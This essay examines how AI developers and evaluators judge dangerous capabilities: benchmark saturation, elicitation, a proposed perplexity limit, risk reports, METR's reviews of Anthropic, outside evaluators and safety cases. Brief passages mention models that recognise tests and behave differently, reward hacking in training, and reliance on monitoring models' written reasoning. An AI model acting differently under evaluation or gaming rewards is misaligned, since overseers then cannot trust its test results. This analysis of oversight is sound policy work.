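Companies can try to measure dangerous abilities directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. California's law requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use but lets them choose what those thresholds are.

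Many of the tests behind these frameworks are meant to show that a model lacks an ability. For example, a company worried that its model could help a novice make a dangerous virus might write 50 practical laboratory questions that anyone attempting this would have to solve, and decide to add safeguards if the model answers more than 20% correctly. If the model answers none correctly, the company can be 95% confident that the model's success rate on questions of this kind is below about 6%. A model that cannot handle these steps is very unlikely to guide a novice through the whole project.

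A high score is much less informative. A model that answers 45 of the questions might be able to guide the novice, or it might fail at a step the test left out. The test is therefore conclusive only while models do badly on it. Once they all score highly, the test is saturated, and the company can no longer use it to rule out the danger.

A standard formula for test scores shows why this happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places models and tests on a single scale, with an expected score of 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic uses this approach to combine many tests into one number. If a = 1, a model scores 27% when its ability is one unit below the test's difficulty, 73% when it is one unit above, 95% at three units above and 99%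 at five. The same two-unit improvement therefore adds 46 points in the middle of the range but only four at the top, where a few badly written questions can hide it completely.

This has happened repeatedly to well-known tests. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the practical ceiling at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, saturated much faster. The best model scored about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Neither test was designed to measure danger, but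 both show how quickly a hard test can become easy. A company that had used Tier 4 to rule out research-level mathematical ability in its models would have needed a replacement within 14 months.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had the same trouble with tests closer to the concerns of safety frameworks. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) noted that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less and that the best models could already do many of them. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) again stressed the need for longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours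 on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that pace, a model that starts at one-hour tasks outgrows a set of eight-hour tasks in three doublings, or about 11 months. A replacement set with longer tasks also costs more, because someone has to time people on each task. Timing three skilled people on each of 50 27-hour tasks would take more than 4,000 hours of paid work, and another two doublings would bring the best models to tasks of more than 100 hours.

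A saturated test errs on the side of caution if the company sticks to its threshold, because any model that scores above it gets the safeguards, whether or not it is dangerous. A compute threshold, like Safe Harbor, errs in the opposite direction as it becomes outdated, letting through a growing number of dangerous cases. A company can lose the protection of a saturated test if it decides the test has become too easy and raises the test's threshold or drops the test. It then needs other evidence that the model is safe, which usually means asking specialists to judge.

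### When a pass is misleading

A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Testers might do this badly by giving the model poor instructions, withholding tools that real users will have, stopping it too early, or counting a refusal to answer as an inability to answer.

The number of attempts can matter a great deal. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time looks harmless in a test that allows one try per task. If an attacker can run it 50 times and recognise a success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so it overstates the attacker's chance if the model keeps making the same mistake. It fits tasks like breaking into a computer, where success is obvious, better than tasks like growing a virus, where each failed attempt takes weeks.

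Elicitation differs even in published comparisons between companies. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that when Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's in December 2026, it ran its own in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in their public settings. A developer has the best access to its own model, but it also has the most to gain from testing half-heartedly if a high score would trigger costly safeguards. Outside testers have less reason to do so, but often have less time and access than the model's eventual users. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a pass even less informative.

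A rule that fixes only the questions and the passing score leaves the tools, the number of attempts and the budget unspecified. It could specify these too, but they would go out of date along with the questions, as people discovered better ways to use the same model.

### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that might avoid both problems. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to guess the next token from the ones before it. If it gives the actual next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

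log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n.

Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that was always certain and right would score zero. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on part of its internal source code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports Pachocki's remark that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

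Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a broader version on 30 November. Companies would agree on how intelligent AI should be allowed to become and require safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

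Perplexity is a better basis for a threshold than compute because it measures the result of training rather than the resources used, so developers cannot avoid the threshold by training more efficiently. It also saturates less easily than a set of questions, since a better model can nearly always predict some text better. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, well before release. This matters because in August 2026 Anthropic already had an internal model with almost the same loss as the strongest model it had released by early December.

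However, the number does not show what a model can do. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) examined five families of models on 12 multiple-choice tests. It found that prediction is difficult partly because a model's test score depends on how much probability it gives to a few specific wrong answers as well as to the right one, which is harder to forecast than its overall loss. A limit at 0.70 might therefore come just before a dangerous ability appears or well after it.

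It might also come very soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's strongest internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. Its successors would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the recent rate, or in about a year and a half at the old one. They would reach 0.68 in four months at the recent rate, or in well over two years at the old one. The recent trend is based on few models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI acknowledged having little test data.

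### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. The evidence is a comparison between loss and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score described above.

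| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The first four models are OpenAI's. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o because OpenAI put it through far more reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. That is a serious defect in a safety limit, which has to establish that the models it permits are not too capable.

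Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game. Customers never see a model's loss, so a developer could make it look worse with almost no harm to the product, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by leaving the test text in an unfamiliar format. Reinforcement learning could then produce the same finished model. To lower its score on a broad set of ability tests, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that auditors could more easily catch the lie. The point about a worse product is convincing, but the point about auditing is less so, because weak elicitation can also lower a score without anyone lying.

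Finally, Kaplan expects that capping pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers less safe. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores in ways nobody intended, and Anthropic uses thousands of training environments in which that could happen. Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through reinforcement learning at the same time. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores fell as model size increased, from 3.19 for the smallest to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It covers only one company's models, and it compares sizes without varying the amount of reinforcement learning, whereas he expects a cap to change both.

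OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering, and OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the models used as monitors would improve too. If OpenAI's concern turns out to be the larger one, a cap on pretraining would help in a way that a cap on test scores would not.

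A common limit also needs a common measurement, which does not yet exist. Each company uses its own text and units, so OpenAI's 0.76 and Anthropic's 0.237 cannot be compared. Mowshowitz notes that the result also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. The companies could agree on one set of text and a unit such as loss per character. The text would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict it too well, so somebody other than the companies would probably have to hold it and run the measurements.

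Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a combined ability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability score would have flagged o3. But it is built from benchmarks, so it can keep rising only if researchers keep adding tests that the best models still fail.

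## Judgment-based determinations about AI models

When a test has saturated, someone has to weigh its scores against other evidence. AI companies record these judgments in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its test results and safeguards. A risk report covers a company's most important models together and presents a reasoned conclusion about how dangerous they are. Both resemble the written analysis that a HIPAA expert must keep, except that companies publish much of them.

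### How Anthropic and OpenAI decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its own specialists gather test results, evidence about how the models behave and descriptions of the safeguards. They estimate how much risk remains from each threat and say whether the benefits justify it. After colleagues criticise the draft, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The board and trust need to approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

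The policy requires an outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The trust can also request a review at any time.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has a similar structure. Staff run automated tests, then slower studies such as trials with human participants. They write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of senior employees recommends a decision, the company's leadership makes it, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI publishes its results and reasoning for major releases and uses outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them.

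OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's highest threshold is met when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met when the overall rate of progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

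### From test scores to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was closer to a checklist. It defined levels of ability and the safeguards each one required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the best ones changed too often for the board to approve each version. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. The company's review of its first year under the policy suggests that the fixed procedures had not guaranteed good tests. One round of evaluations was three days late, and some evaluations omitted basic techniques such as giving the model several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The omissions were much harder to check for than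 the delay, but more likely to hide a dangerous ability.

The first major decision under the looser approach came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of the model and software that blocks dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give novices serious help with biological weapons. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add a lot of risk.

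A strict rule with a limit of 2.8 would have cleared the model. But each average had a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12). Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the danger and applied the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks.

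Choosing stronger safeguards did not ensure that they worked. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its chemical and biological classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months. It revised its past risk rating for the worse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name.

Tests of AI research ability were the next to become inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the relevant threshold, but admitted that ruling out the higher capability level required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The new version calls for "a strong argument" that risks are contained, because Anthropic had found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid". It also separates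 what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry recommendations if competitors do not.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model assessed under the new policy. Anthropic's system card covers expert attempts to misuse the model, trials with human participants and automated tests. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, notes that the conclusion that catastrophic risk was low involved judgment calls because the model had saturated many of the tests. Two months later, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic relied partly on records of where the model fell short of human researchers in 886 internal uses.

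### What staff surveys can show

Anthropic has also asked employees how much its models help them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, wunan quotes a critic's account of one system card in which the heaviest users reported that AI doubled their productivity, taking the median answer. That card was for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Employees put the figure at about four for Mythos Preview, and by November 2026 at about twelve for internal models, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own view.)

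These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's threshold, which concerns the company's overall progress. In an example from the policy, the company's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so "effective compute" grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two normal years of progress in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold. If training compute still triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement.

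Working three times as fast would not be enough, because researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally and algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. In this model, if researchers work u times as fast, overall progress runs at (1 + √u)/2 times the normal rate.

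| Speed-up in researchers' work | Models in use | Implied rate of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 times normal |
| 4 | Claude Mythos Preview | 1.5 times |
| 12 | Internal models, autumn 2026 | 2.2 times |

The last figure is above the threshold, but it would fall below if employees had moderately overestimated their speed-up. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees did the same, the true speed-up would be eight and the overall rate 1.9. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's employees did, since the programmers in the experiment used much weaker tools. Progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easiest ideas, which lowers all three rates, and Cotra thinks a doubling now needs a speed-up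 of about ten.

METR (2026), which has also run such surveys, considers them a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. The main flaw is that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. An expert can therefore reach the right conclusion with a poor argument, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether the argument was sound.

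### Had AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The report covered an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared stronger than any model on sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company rated the risk from automated research as "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems.

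Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

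The numerical difference is trivial, but because the threshold is exactly two, rounding in one direction meant telling the public that the company had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found that the report had understated the acceleration and that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. It still agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The threshold is meant to give early warning, so a model can cross it before becoming dangerous.

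On the same day, METR published its own investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined test score.

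| Way of estimating the change since October 2025 | Rate compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the combined score | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't establish whether the rate is above or below two. METR also offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

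The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

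Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That is a fair inference, but readers have to trust how METR interpreted the hidden evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations.

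Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had said that week, in its filing for investors, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra argued that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

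The policy permits this, because the threshold applies if the company observes "or expects" a doubling. This is an advantage over a fixed test, which can only measure an existing model. But relying on an expectation also made the announcement compatible with the August report. If Anthropic had based its decision on observations, it would have had to explain when the doubling began and whether the earlier "not yet" was wrong. The filing leaves both questions open, and the redactions prevent outsiders from answering them.

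The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause protects the public from misuse of those models but does not by itself restrict their use inside the company, where the acceleration is happening.

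### Checks on the people who judge

HIPAA says little about who may check an expert's work. Anthropic's policy says more, although the company wrote it and can change it.

| Safeguard | HIPAA expert | Anthropic's own determination | Outside reviewer under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Relevant knowledge and experience, no licence | "Subject matter experts" on the staff | Experience with tests for dangerous abilities and how they can mislead |
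| Independence | No requirement; the data holder chooses | The chief executive and a senior employee decide | No financial interest or close personal ties; the trust approves the choice |
| Access | The dataset and its intended use | All internal evidence | The risk report with almost nothing removed |
| Publication | None; the regulator can ask for the analysis | A public version that discloses each redaction | A public review without confidential details |
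| Expiry | None required | A new report every three to six months | None, but the review concerns a dated report |

The largest improvement over HIPAA is that Anthropic must reexamine its risks within six months. That is still a long time in AI, because at the pace METR estimated in November, the length of the tasks models can complete more than triples in six months. The policy therefore also requires an analysis within 30 days of the company finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

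An expiry date helps less if the standard changes in the meantime. Anthropic revised its definition of the research threshold in April and again in July 2026. The July version makes clear that a steady or slowing overall rate of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is sensible, because the threshold is meant to detect a self-reinforcing process. But a company has an obvious conflict of interest when it interprets a threshold that its own models are approaching. HIPAA experts, by contrast, cannot change the "very small" risk standard they apply.

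METR was not paid for the November investigation, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR still needs companies' permission to see anything, and the terms of access varied greatly during 2026.

| METR publication | Evidence it used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests over ten working days | Could review and edit it |
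| 20 October, misalignment section of the August report | The internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| 5 November, pace of research | Eleven weeks inside the company | Could redact it, but METR could disclose that |

The first row describes work that METR (2026) did for the model's system card. The second comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter their conclusions.

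In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and likened them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic gave up the right to veto their reports but kept a right to make narrow redactions. The November report shows how much a company can remove under such a right. The comparison with banks also overstates how secure METR's access is, because bank examiners have a legal right of access that a bank cannot withdraw.

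OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Using four organisations makes it harder for one friendly evaluator to settle a question, but none may be able to make an overall judgment if each sees only its own part.

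### Should evaluators need a licence?

Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments should license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the safety outcomes, the regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them, and lax regulators would lose their licences. This would provide a safeguard that HIPAA lacks, since nobody can stop a careless expert from taking the next client.

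One objection is that companies would choose the most lenient licensed body. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officially recognised credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. A licence prevents this only if the government checks the evaluators' work and is in a position to close one down. A demanding licence could also exclude small research groups, and the field has few experienced evaluators and no settled methods for a licensing exam to test.

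In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later proposed laws requiring outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Even a licensed evaluator has reason not to offend a company if access depends on its invitation, and compulsory access would address that weakness.

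### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument an AI developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Developers will find the first increasingly hard to make as models improve, and the last requires a reason to trust the advisers.

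The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Another claim is that the report covers enough of the ways things could go wrong.

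Setting the argument out like this lets a reviewer challenge one claim instead of arguing about a general verdict of "low". It also lets the reviewer work out how doubts about separate claims combine, which a single overall rating would not allow. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, there is only a 66% chance that all eight are true. This calculation would overstate the doubt about Anthropic's report, because its claims partly back one another up. Monitoring, for instance, matters most if the models are misaligned.

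Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety, has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet, one Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An AI developer could likewise assume that a series of models is safe because none has yet caused a disaster.

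A safety case therefore needs a critic with the time and evidence to look for what its writers missed. METR's investigation came close to providing such a critique on research speed. By contrast, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's report to work from, and called their review of the misalignment argument "relatively lightweight".

Versions of the idea have nevertheless spread. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to explain in a report why they consider the remaining risks acceptable.

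### Hardening principles into rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining judgment with fixed requirements over time. Legislators would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep dangerous models secure, and regulators would closely monitor how developers complied. As everyone learned which practices worked, regulators would turn them into specific rules. For example, a general duty to test for dangerous abilities might become a requirement to follow a particular protocol.

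The proposal assumes that the risks are changing quickly and poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Under those conditions, a detailed rule would probably require the wrong thing and encourage companies to tick boxes. Principles avoid both problems, but they are costly to enforce and leave companies less certain of what they must do. Schuett and colleagues therefore also urged governments to build their regulators' expertise quickly. Without that expertise, regulators would know far less than developers, and a developer could satisfy a vague principle with a persuasive document.

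Anthropic's policy has moved in the opposite direction, from planned tests to arguments. This change supports the view that detailed rules came too early for these risks, at least in the company's judgment. It is weaker evidence about what a regulator should have done, because a company also gains freedom when it loosens its own commitments.

The European Union has come closest to the proposed sequence. The AI Act sets general duties, and the code of practice adds more specific commitments that companies can adopt to show compliance. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce these duties. In California, no regulator is responsible for approving developers' safety frameworks or turning good practices into common rules.

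Principles may also never become specific rules. In 2000, HHS thought it was too early to put a number on a "very small" risk, and it still has not set one. Legislators who want specific rules could write a review date into the law and require the regulator to either adopt them by then or publicly explain why the evidence does not yet support them.
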